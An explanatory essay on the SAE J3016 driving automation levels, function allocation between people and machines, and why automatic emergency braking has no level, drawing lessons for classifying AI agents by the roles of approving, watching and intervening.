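# Classifying automation by role rather than capability: the SAE driving levels and what they imply for AI agents

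## What the SAE driving levels are

The SAE levels of driving automation are six categories, numbered 0 to 5, for features that take over some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Carmakers use them when they describe a motorway assistant as "Level 2", and newspapers when they call a robotaxi "Level 4". The levels are defined in J3016, whose current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, wrote this edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the worldwide federation of national standards bodies. ISO published its version as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), number ISO/SAE PAS 22736,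 which differs only in its name, its number and minor editing. SAE's version is free, while ISO charges 181 Swiss francs.

SAE International first published J3016 in January 2014 as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle* (2014), which defined the three highest levels in detail and only sketched the others. It issued revisions in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the 2021 revision chiefly clarified the distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 and added terms for remote support.

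A successor to ISO's 2021 text is in preparation but had not come out by September 2026, when the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed the 2021 text as current and under review. DIN, the German standards body, lists the project as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, with a start date of August 2023 and a document number that marks it as a committee draft.

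SAE International gives four purposes for the levels. The first is to clarify the human driver's role while a system is running. The others are to help people who write laws and standards settle what their rules cover, to give engineers a framework for specifications, and to save everyone time with a shorthand. Use of the document that defines the levels is voluntary, and it imposes no requirements. For example, an engineer may correctly classify a feature as Level 3 rather than Level 4 because it sometimes relies on a remote person to take over, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the feature is "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

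### The terms behind the numbers

Everything in J3016 rests on the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International breaks it into six subtasks:

1. steering;
2. accelerating and braking;
3. watching the road, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and preparing to respond to them;
4. carrying out the response;
5. planning manoeuvres;
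6. making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

A driver who comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road does all six subtasks within a few seconds. She sees the cyclist and an oncoming van, decides to wait and then overtake, slows down, signals, steers out, and brakes and returns to her lane if a second van appears. Subtasks 3 and 4 are so closely tied that SAE gives them a joint name, object and event detection and response.

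The dynamic driving task does not include choosing where to go, when to leave or which route to take. SAE follows J. A. Michon's 1985 division of driving into strategic effort (planning the trip), tactical effort (deciding whether to overtake, choosing a speed) and operational effort (the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane), and includes only the tactical and operational effort in the task. A navigation app that picks the route therefore does not affect the level, even though it automates something drivers used to do with a map.

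A driving automation system is hardware and software that performs part or all of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. This excludes emergency braking and other momentary interventions. One system can supply several features, each of which is a single function at one level and in one set of conditions. Levels apply to features, so a single car might offer adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead (Level 1), a highway assistant that also steers (Level 2), a traffic-jam feature (Level 3) and automated valet parking (Level 4). Its owner can still switch everything off and drive at Level 0. The term "Level 3 car" is therefore misleading, because the car has at least one Level 3 feature but its owner will probably spend a good part of most trips driving at a lower level.

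SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the hardware and software can perform the *entire* dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. The term is narrower than the similar-sounding "driving automation system". The highway assistant in the example above steers, accelerates and brakes, but it is not an automated driving system because its driver has to watch the road. The traffic-jam feature is one because it does all of the driving while it is on, although it works only in slow freeway traffic.

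A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers meant it to work. These can include road type, speed, weather, time of day, geography and the presence of things like lane markings. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by a fixed route and only in daylight. In practice, the edge of the domain can be unclear. SAE describes a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines. It can keep driving through a short faded stretch by using a digital map or following the car in front, but if the lines stay faded for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over.

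The fallback is the response when a system fails or is about to leave its operational design domain. The level determines who performs it and what it consists of. If the adaptive cruise control on a Level 1 car stops working, the driver resumes control of the speed. If a Level 3 traffic-jam feature meets a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a request to intervene, and the person takes the wheel and steers around the wreckage. In both cases the trip continues. A Level 4 vehicle that fails in a city centre cannot rely on a person to take over, so it turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help.

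The parked car on the shoulder is in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A person performing the fallback may bring the vehicle to this state or keep driving, but an automated driving system performing the fallback always tries to reach it. The vehicle does not have to be in a safe parking spot to meet this definition. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the system may leave the active lanes before stopping, as a high-speed freeway feature does in one of SAE's examples, or stop in its current lane.

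SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can do one may not be able to do the other. Level 3 is for systems that can drive for hours in their domain but cannot reach a minimal risk condition when, for example, a radar sensor fails on a road without a shoulder.

### The six levels

The table below describes the levels in these terms. "System" means the driving automation system, and each row applies while the feature is on.

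| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Is the operational design domain limited? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Yes |
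| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | No |

At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, but not both. At Levels 1 and 2 the system detects some things, such as lane lines or the car in front, which it needs to steer or keep its distance. It cannot recognise or respond to some events, however, so the driver must keep watching the road. The fallback-ready user at Level 3 need not watch the road but must take over when the system issues a request to intervene or when a failure is evident, such as a blown tyre. Planning manoeuvres and signalling have no column of their own. Like the rest of the driving task, they fall to the driver at Levels 1 and 2 unless the feature does them, and to the system from Level 3 up.

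The table shows which tasks pass from the driver to the system at each level. The system takes over steering and speed in two steps, at Levels 1 and 2, then watching the road at Level 3 and the fallback at Level 4. The only difference between Levels 4 and 5 is that Level 5 has no limits on the domain. A Level 5 system still only has to manage the roads and conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, so it may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. SAE added Level 5 itself and took most of the scheme from five levels that the German Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2013.

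Three of the table's four columns name a party, and none measures performance. A Level 2 feature that drifts towards the kerb every few miles has the same row as one that holds its lane all day, because in both cases the system steers and the driver watches. The last column comes closest to describing ability, but it records only whether limits exist, not how tight they are. The truck with its single 30-mile route gets the same "yes" as a system that could handle every motorway in a country.

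### What "role" means

The table names parties because SAE International defines the levels by the role that each actor plays in the dynamic driving task and the fallback. The three actors are the human user, the driving automation system, and the rest of the vehicle. SAE defines an actor's role as its *expected* role, "based on the design of the driving automation system in question", which need not match what the actor does. The standard's example is a driver who has switched on adaptive cruise control and stops paying attention to the road. That person is still the driver, because the feature's design relies on a driver to watch the road, and the level is still Level 1.

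In SAE's account, the roles follow from the design of the system together with the instructions to the user, and neither a malfunction nor a negligent user changes them. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel while a Level 3 feature is on is still the fallback-ready user, even though they are not ready to take over. Similarly, a feature designed to be Level 5 does not become Level 4 just because it encounters one road where it cannot operate.

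The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on what it knows about the feature's design, development and testing. SAE holds that no test or set of tests could conclusively establish the level from the outside. An advantage of this approach is that the level stays the same throughout a drive, and a person can learn from it before setting off what the design will require of them. However, the level doesn't show whether anyone is meeting those requirements. J3016 treats a fleet of Level 2 cars the same whether the drivers are attentive or on their phones, although the difference matters greatly to anyone on the road with them.

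Capability plays a part in the standard. An automated driving system is by definition capable of the entire dynamic driving task, and a Level 4 feature has to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition without a person's help. SAE International describes the elements of the table as minimum capabilities for each level. A manufacturer that gives a job to the system is therefore claiming that the system can do it. The level does not measure how well the system does that job, whether in crashes per million miles or in comfort, so the numbers do not rank features from worse to better.

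The SAE levels classify driving automation by role, but even SAE International has described them in terms of capability. Its 2021 press release introduced J3016 as the industry's most-cited reference for "driving automation capabilities". The wording may partly reflect the document's history. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes an effort that began by fixing a common technical terminology and only gradually expanded to recognise the human roles. A reader who takes "Level 4" as a measure of driving skill will misread product comparisons, as well as rules that refer to the levels.

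People who want to classify AI agents face a similar choice. An agent here is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as editing files, sending messages or buying things. Agents can be sorted by the difficulty of the tasks they can finish, or by role: who approves an action before it happens, who is supposed to be watching, and who has to step in when the agent gets stuck or breaks something. J3016 is the best-known attempt to classify machines by role, and it has been in use long enough for its strengths, and the ways people typically misread it, to become clear. What does classifying by role imply for the people who use a system, the companies that label it and the courts that assign blame? What would a scale for agents look like if it were built on the same principle?

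## Two bases for dividing work: ability and responsibility

One way to divide work between people and machines is by ability, giving each part of the job to whichever party does it better. The other is by responsibility, deciding who must answer for how each part turns out and then making sure that party is able to act. The two methods often produce the same division, but they can differ on tasks such as watching a motorway for debris. When they do, the drivers of two cars with the same sensors may have quite different duties.

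Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call deciding how to divide work between people and machines "function allocation". A function is a piece of work, such as keeping a car in its lane. "Ability" here means the same as "capability".

### The Fitts list

The best-known attempt to divide work by ability comes from air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, advised a US government board on research for a future control system. They were ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, and they wanted to know what people could do better than the machines of the day, and the reverse. Their answer had eleven entries, six in favour of people and five in favour of machines. Later writers called it the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines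 are better at". These are some of the entries:

| People did better | Machines did better |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Doing many things at once |
| Reasoning from particular cases to a general rule | Reasoning from given rules, including computation |

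Some entries were based on experiments. In one, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see the instrument panel. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft, far longer than an automatic pilot would need. Fitts and colleagues admitted that they had little more than informed opinion for other entries.

A designer who takes the list literally would break the job into functions, work out which abilities each one needs, and assign it to the person or the machine, whichever is better at those abilities. Fitts and colleagues never proposed this method, and their report contains several warnings against using the list that way. They pointed out that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They also named considerations the list leaves out, including cost, training and the loss of skills that people seldom use. For example,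 a pilot who relies on automatic landing equipment may get worse at landing by hand.

Fitts and colleagues warned most strongly against automating everything routine and having a person watch in case the machine breaks down. They thought this was one of the worst jobs to give anyone who has to stay alert, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. Someone who has to take over in an emergency also needs to know what was happening just before it. They preferred to have machines monitor people. The railways had long done something similar, with people moving the traffic along and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions.

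### Why the list has lasted

Sixty years later, de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, made the fullest case for the list. They cite a 1997 review in which practitioners still used it, or some variant, more than any other technique. According to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*, most methods still divide work mainly by comparing the capabilities of people and automation, and only then take into account cost, regulations and workers' health and safety.

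De Winter and Dodou argue that the list is simple, applies to almost any kind of work and gives a definite answer. Its rivals usually lack at least one of these virtues. For example, one later model calculates how long a car should delay messages to its driver, given the driver's age, the car's speed and the curvature of the road. The model is precise, but it covers only that task, and de Winter and Dodou doubt that its calculations would hold outside the laboratory. Theories that emphasise cooperation between people and machines are broader, but they list many things to consider without providing a way to decide whether to automate a given function. The list also fits what engineers do, which is mostly to automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to people.

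This is a good defence of the list as a description. De Winter and Dodou treat it as a scientific theory meant to explain or predict the allocations engineers make, and they say explicitly that it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. A theory could predict very well which jobs companies will outsource without showing that they should. A designer deciding who should watch the road needs advice, and the argument for the list's persistence does little to show that its advice is good.

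Some of the entries are also out of date. Fitts and colleagues wrote that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could reason inductively, and machine learning now does that. De Winter and Dodou concede that not all eleven entries still hold. Fitts himself had lost confidence in the effort by 1962, when he called it "trivial and somewhat misleading". The method is still usable, because a designer can redo the comparison with current machines. But each time machines improve, the person is left with fewer functions, and nothing in the method ensures that those functions form a sensible job.

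Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, discuss the extreme case, leftover allocation, in which designers automate whatever the technology permits and assume that a person will do the rest. That person tends to be left watching the automation and dealing with the unusual conditions in which it fails. This strategy produces the arrangement that Fitts and colleagues warned against.

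### Two objections to comparing

Jordan, whom de Winter and Dodou quote, accepted in 1963 that the facts in the Fitts lists were correct but objected to comparing people with machines. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe the work in terms that suit a machine, such as speed, precision and error rate. If the description is exact enough, an engineer can in principle build a machine that does the work better, so the person loses every comparison that the designer can define properly. Jordan saw people and machines as complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are consistent but inflexible, so a good design combines human flexibility with machine consistency instead of comparing the two separately for each function.

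De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities, such as judgement and improvisation, that nobody could describe in mechanical terms. That reply was stronger in 1951 than it is now, since it depends on engineers still being unable to describe them that way. Fitts had seen the difficulty too, and wrote in 1962 that failing to build a machine that matched a person at some function only showed how little psychologists understood about how people perform it. Jordan's alternative also has a weakness, because a designer can agree that people and machines are complementary and still not know whether to automate the steering.

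Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They reject the assumption that a designer can hand one function to a machine and leave the rest of a person's work as it was. If a job has ten functions and a machine takes four, the person may keep the other six in an altered form and also acquire some new ones.

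Feigh and Pritchett give an example from the cockpit, in which the pilot controls the aircraft's pitch by hand while an autothrottle controls its speed. Pitch and speed affect each other, so whenever the autothrottle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the resulting change in pitch. This correction is new work that wasn't on the original list of functions. Automation can also reduce the crew's average workload but add to it when they are already busy. When an air traffic controller changes the route of a highly automated airliner, the crew may have to reprogram the flight computer while answering the controller and finding the right charts.

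Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and automation "get along together" instead of asking who does what. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two properties that would help. People should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they should be able to redirect it easily when they see a need. Both are sensible requirements for a driving feature, but a driver who can see what the steering is about to do, and can easily correct it, still needs to know whether watching the road is her job. Dekker and Woods are right that an allocation has to include the work it creates, but the allocation is still necessary.

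### Starting from who must answer

A designer who divides work by responsibility first decides who must answer for an outcome, such as a collision, and then checks that this party has the authority and ability to prevent it. Ability is still a requirement, but it isn't the reason for assigning the work to that party.

Four words are easy to confuse here:

- *Ability* is having the means to do something. It includes information, time and equipment as well as skill.
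- *Authority* is being assigned or permitted to do it.
- *Control* is actually doing it.
- *Responsibility* is having to answer for the result. Before the event it takes the form of a duty, and afterwards it may take the form of blame.

A party's responsibility shouldn't exceed its authority, and its authority shouldn't exceed its ability. For example, a driving instructor has to prevent the learner's worst mistakes, so the car has a second brake pedal, which gives her the authority to stop it. She also needs the ability to do so, which requires a clear view of the road and enough time to react. Without the pedal, she would have the same duty but no way to carry it out. The pedal would be little use if her side of the windscreen were covered, because she couldn't tell when to press it.

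Even when a machine can steer, nobody can hold it to account, so responsibility has to rest with a person or company behind it, such as the manufacturer. Feigh and Pritchett think that designers tend to forget this and so judge machines by a lower standard than people. Designers ask whether a human colleague can do the work and who will be accountable for the result, but they often ask only whether a machine can do the work under expected conditions. Responsibility then stays with the people nearby, unless someone has shown that the automation is safe in every foreseeable condition.

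An authority–responsibility mismatch occurs when one party performs a function and another must answer for it. Woods identified the problem in 1985. Airline cockpits are the standard example, because the autopilot does much of the flying while the crew remains responsible for the flight. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) explain in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* that the responsible party has to obtain information about the work, monitor whoever is doing it and perhaps intervene. A designer who lists only who performs each function will overlook the effort this takes.

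Ijtsma and colleagues estimated the effort by simulating three aircraft on their way to land at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. They divided eight groups of tasks, such as controlling speed and dealing with unusual situations, between the flight crews and an air traffic controller. The five patterns of division ranged from everything on the ground to everything in the air. They applied these patterns separately to authority and responsibility, which gave 25 combinations. Authority and responsibility match completely in only five. In one of the two complete mismatches, the crews perform all eight groups of tasks and the controller answers for them.

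The simulated crews and controller acted instantly and never made errors, so any extra load came from the allocation itself. Each party's total load, including both tasks and monitoring, depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority. The parties needed to exchange the most information for tasks when they shared the work about equally, while the amount they needed to exchange for monitoring depended on the mismatches between authority and responsibility.

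The program automatically added a monitoring action whenever the responsible party wasn't the one doing the work, so the simulation can't show that such mismatches cause monitoring. It shows how much monitoring there would be, and when, if responsible people checked every action. Real people skip some checks, which makes their load lighter than the simulation suggests but leaves them responsible for the actions they didn't check.

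Removing every mismatch isn't necessarily the best policy, since an allocation can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, Johnson's report to NASA, uses eight measures, including workload, interruptions, mission performance and mismatches. The study simulated an airliner's arrival under four allocations, from highly automated to mostly manual, and counted the monitoring caused by mismatches separately from other monitoring. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) also simulated a descent and concluded that designers need to examine such measures together because they may conflict. For example, a crew that flies by hand has no mismatch with the autopilot but has more flying to do.

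### One motorway feature, divided both ways

The designer of a motorway driving feature must decide whether the driver or the system will keep the car in the centre of its lane, and which of them will watch for debris such as a ladder or a shredded tyre. Lane centring is easy to allocate. It requires constant small corrections, which machines make quickly and without getting bored, so a designer using an ability list would automate it. A designer who starts from responsibility could do the same, as long as whoever is responsible for the steering can correct it.

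The two designers may disagree about who should watch for debris. In 1951, a designer using the list would have chosen a person, since recognising a ladder at a distance depends on perceiving patterns. Suppose a manufacturer now repeats the comparison on long, dull trips and finds that, for every 1,000 pieces of debris, its system misses 30 and ordinary drivers miss 100 (invented figures). A designer who divides work by ability would now give the job to the machine.

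The other designer asks who will be responsible for the 30 that the system misses. If the manufacturer won't be, and has designed the feature assuming that a driver will deal with them, then the driver has to keep watching, even though she is worse at it. She has the authority, because she can brake or steer at any time, and she has the ability as long as she is looking at the road. The system can also look for debris, but she can't rely on it.

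The cost of each choice depends on what the driver does:

| Who is watching | Debris missed per 1,000 pieces |
| --- | --- |
| Driver alone | 100 |
| System alone | 30 |
| System, plus a driver who watches as well as she would alone | 3 |
| System, plus a driver who catches half of what it misses | 15 |
| System, plus a driver who has stopped watching | 30 |

The figure of 3 is based on the assumption that the driver misses a tenth of the 30 pieces of debris that the system misses, just as she misses a tenth of all debris. This is optimistic, because a grey plank at dusk is hard for both of them to see.

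If the manufacturer gives the machine the job of watching the road, the driver can do something else, and nobody is in a position to catch the 30 misses. The manufacturer is then responsible for those misses, and it also has to build a system that can brake or change lanes without help when it detects debris.

If the driver remains responsible for watching the road, there may be far fewer collisions, but she gets little out of the feature. She has to watch for hours in case the system misses something, and people are bad at this. If she stops watching, the number of misses goes back to 30 and she is to blame for all of them. The allocation satisfies the rule that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability on paper, but it may not in practice, because the feature makes it harder for her to sustain the attention she needs to catch the debris.

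A manufacturer can also mix ability and responsibility dangerously, by advertising how well the system detects debris while the manual makes the driver responsible for watching the road. Drivers who judge by the system's ability will conclude that they can look away, and its good record will seem to confirm this until it misses something.

### What J3016 records

Under J3016, a driving feature is Level 2 if the driver has to keep watching the road. Spotting debris better than drivers do isn't enough to make it Level 3, because the system would also have to handle stopped cars, merging lorries and everything else the driver would have been watching for. A Level 2 feature and a Level 3 feature could still have identical debris detectors.

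J3016 is closer to the responsibility approach than to the Fitts list, because it defines roles by what each party is supposed to do, not by which party would do it better. Its roles resemble responsibility in the sense of a duty before the event, while the law decides who pays after a crash. Level 2 is demanding because authority and responsibility are mismatched. The system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to correct it when it goes wrong, and therefore has to monitor it.

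J3016 gives people a way to record how a manufacturer has divided the work between driver and system, but it doesn't recommend one division over another. The manufacturer may have left monitoring the road to the driver because its sensors are poor, or because they are excellent but it still doesn't want to be responsible for what they miss. The feature is Level 2 in either case. Since a level can be assigned whether or not the work is divided well, anyone defending a particular division needs a separate argument for it.

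Unlike the SAE levels, earlier scales of automation graded how much the computer does on its own. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that decides and acts without consulting anyone. At the levels in between, the computer might suggest an action, wait for approval or allow time for a veto. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied similar grades separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system that finds debris but leaves the braking to the driver would therefore score high on the first stage and low on the last.

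Feigh and Pritchett object that such scales are defined by what the machine can do, which makes it easy to forget what the person must do. This criticism is a little harsh on the 1978 scale, whose middle levels depend on whether a person approves or can veto an action. But neither scale records who watches the road or who takes over after a failure. Both would give automatic steering the same grade whether or not the driver had to watch for obstacles such as ladders.

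## Why automatic emergency braking has no level

Automatic emergency braking detects a likely collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. It acts without needing approval, at the most dangerous moments of a drive, and it roughly halves how often cars hit the vehicle in front. Yet it has no SAE level, while adaptive cruise control, which mainly saves the driver some work with the pedals, is Level 1.

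The SAE levels apply only to driving automation that is sustained. Automatic emergency braking is not sustained, so it has no level.

### What "sustained" means

SAE International defines sustained operation as performing part or all of the driving task "both between and across external events". An external event is anything on the road that requires a response, such as another vehicle, a lane marking or a traffic sign. A sustained function has to respond to these events and keep working between them.

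Emergency braking does only half the job of controlling speed. It brakes when a lorry ahead stops suddenly, but on an empty road the driver controls the speed alone. Conventional cruise control does only the other half, since it can hold a set speed such as 65 miles per hour but doesn't slow down for a queue ahead.

| Function | When nothing calls for a response | When something does | Sustained? | Level |
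| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic emergency braking | Does nothing | Brakes to avoid or soften a collision | No | None |
| Electronic stability control | Does nothing | Brakes individual wheels to stop a skid | No | None |
| Lane keeping assistance | Does nothing | Steers briefly when the car drifts towards a lane line | No | None |
| Conventional cruise control | Holds a set speed | Does nothing | No | None |
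| Adaptive cruise control | Holds a set speed | Slows to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead | Yes | 1 |
| Lane centring | Steers along the middle of the lane | Follows the lane as it bends | Yes | 1 |

Lane keeping and lane centring are easy to confuse, since both steer the car by the lane lines. Lane keeping occasionally nudges the steering wheel, while lane centring steers all the time.

A feature can count as "sustained" even if it operates only briefly. One of SAE's examples of a Level 1 feature steers a car into a parallel parking space while the driver works the pedals. The manoeuvre may take half a minute, but the feature steers from start to finish.

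SAE International excludes momentary actions such as automatic emergency braking from its levels because they leave the driver's role unchanged. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, a report from an industry research consortium whose work informed J3016, gives the same reason. A driver whose car has emergency braking still has to steer, control her speed, watch the road and brake herself. Adaptive cruise control changes her role because it regulates the gap to the car in front while she supervises it, for example by noticing if it follows too closely in a bend.

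A driver with automatic emergency braking has to watch the road as carefully as she would without it, because its designers don't intend her to rely on it to watch for her. Its sensors do monitor the road for the whole trip, so someone could argue that the system is sustained in that one respect, but this doesn't reduce how carefully she has to watch.

Conventional cruise control fits this reasoning less neatly. It lets the driver rest her foot for hours, which changes her everyday driving more than emergency braking does. The best reason to exclude it is that she still has to make every change of speed that traffic requires, so she still controls the speed. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but someone designing another scale could draw it elsewhere.

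SAE International says that functions such as automatic emergency braking are not classifiable "other than at Level 0". Level 0 describes the driving, not the functions. It means that a person performs the entire driving task, with or without the help of safety systems. Someone driving a car with emergency braking and someone driving a 1970s car without it are therefore both driving at Level 0.

### Three principles of operation

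For functions that fall outside the levels, J3016 points to a broader scheme by Shi, Gasser and colleagues (2020), in *The Principles of Operation Framework*. They work at the German Federal Highway Research Institute, whose earlier levels SAE adapted, and at a Fraunhofer research institute. The scheme sorts functions by how they affect the driving:

- **Principle A, information and warnings.** These affect the car only if the driver acts on them. Examples are a lane departure warning and a display of the current speed limit.
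- **Principle B, sustained automation.** This covers SAE Levels 1 to 5.
- **Principle C, crash-avoidance intervention.** These functions control the car briefly in a dangerous situation, as emergency braking does.

One product can combine principles. For example, a car may sound a collision warning (A) and then brake if the driver ignores it (C).

Shi and colleagues call emergency braking intensive but discontinuous automation. They complain that leaving it out of the levels makes it less visible than it should be, given its effect on safety. They give interventions a separate set of levels instead of fitting them into SAE's.

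Gasser, Frey and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Definitions for Automated Driving and ADAS*, set out an earlier version of this scale. They note that people had usually put such functions at Level 1, which they consider inconsistent because the functions don't operate continuously. Their scale has three grades:

- *Alpha* functions strengthen or correct what the driver is doing. For example, some brakes add pressure once the driver has begun to brake.
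- *Beta* functions act in place of a driver who hasn't acted. Automatic emergency braking belongs here, and the driver has to take over again immediately afterwards.
- *Gamma* functions take complete control and also manage the return of control to the driver.

Each grade has one version for an imminent collision and another for a less urgent danger, such as drifting out of a lane. The scale leaves out stability control, which senses the road only indirectly, through the movement of the wheels and the car. SAE International describes the three principles in J3016 but doesn't include these grades.

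Emergency braking is an intervention only when someone else is driving. Once a system performs the whole driving task, emergency braking is no longer a separate feature. A robotaxi has to brake hard if a child runs into the road, but responding to such events is already part of its driving, as it is for a human driver.

Gasser and colleagues allow for an independent safety function that overrides a machine driver just as it would a human one. An engineer might well want such a backup, but it wouldn't affect the SAE level because it doesn't change what the people in the car have to do.

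### Does it deserve a level?

The best objection to the rule is that emergency braking may prevent more crashes than many features that have a level. There is strong evidence that it prevents many crashes, most of it from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), pool their data. The carmakers help direct the research, and MITRE, a nonprofit, analyses the data.

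PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covered 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers. The researchers matched them to police crash reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023 and found 7.7 million that had been in a crash.

A simple comparison of crash counts could mislead, since people who buy newer cars may drive more, or on different roads. The researchers therefore compared crashes in which a car ran into the vehicle ahead with crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind. A car's own emergency braking should affect the former but not the latter, which serve as a measure of how much the car is exposed to traffic. The estimated effect is:

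effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the system) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without it)

Suppose that cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 800 times for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, and cars with it did so 400 times per 1,000 (invented figures). The ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the system's effectiveness is 50%. The researchers also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

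They found that emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The reduction was 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. A follow-up on injuries, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found a reduction of 41.8% in front-to-rear crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. It also allows a comparison with steering functions:

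| Equipment | Type of crash | Reduction in all such crashes | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injuries | Does it include a function with a level? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic emergency braking | Front-to-rear | 49.1% | 55.3% | No |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping | One vehicle leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% | No |
| The same, plus lane centring | One vehicle leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% | Yes, lane centring (Level 1) |

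This method would overstate the system's benefit if automatic braking made a car more likely to be hit from behind, because the number of "struck" crashes would rise. Any such bias seems to have been small. NHTSA's *PARTS*, an overview of the research, reports that an analysis using vehicles' actual mileage estimated a 50% reduction, compared with 48% for the crash-based method.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers knew which functions a car had when it left the factory, but not whether they were switched on when it crashed. This makes the table a poor test of lane centring, which drivers may seldom have used. The percentages for braking and steering also refer to different types of crash. But emergency braking had the larger percentage reduction, and the front-to-rear crashes it addresses were much more common in the data, so it prevented more crashes overall. Emergency braking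 for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant crashes by only 8.5%.

US regulators think automatic emergency braking is valuable enough to require on all new light vehicles. The rule, issued in May 2024 and amended later that year by NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), also requires pedestrian emergency braking and forward collision warning. NHTSA expected the rule to save 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, according to CBT News' *NHTSA finalizes life-saving automatic emergency braking rule*. The systems must work at up to 90 miles per hour for vehicles ahead and 45 for pedestrians (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

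Large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading, because the 2029 deadline stands until the agency takes public comments and issues a final rule. A court challenge to the existing rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

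Almost all new light vehicles already have emergency braking, so the rule would mainly make it work better. NHTSA says the technology has improved less than expected and 2025 models still have trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

The SAE levels classify driving automation by the driver's role. Adaptive cruise control is a Level 1 feature because it changes what the driver has to do, even though its main purpose is convenience. Automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes, but it has no level because the driver's role stays the same. A ranking by safety would not include adaptive cruise control and leave out emergency braking, whatever the crash records of Level 2 to 4 features turn out to be.

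The objection does show that the levels leave out something important, since a buyer who compares two cars by level won't learn whether either has emergency braking. But giving it a level would make the numbers less useful for their purpose. If emergency braking were Level 1, that label would cover both drivers who have handed over control of their speed and drivers who have handed over nothing. The same problem would arise with AI agents if a filter that blocks individual dangerous actions counted as a reason to stop watching the agent. A separate scale, as Shi and colleagues propose, would make emergency braking visible without this confusion. NHTSA named the function and specified what it must be able to do, without needing a level.

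### A car that stops for an unresponsive driver

Some cars brake to a stop if the driver no longer responds. This feature is harder to classify than emergency braking because the car may control its own steering and speed for some time.

SAE International's answer depends on what was happening before the car stopped. Some Level 2 features stop the car if the driver shows no sign of supervising them. These features are still Level 2, because their design requires the driver to supervise them the whole time.

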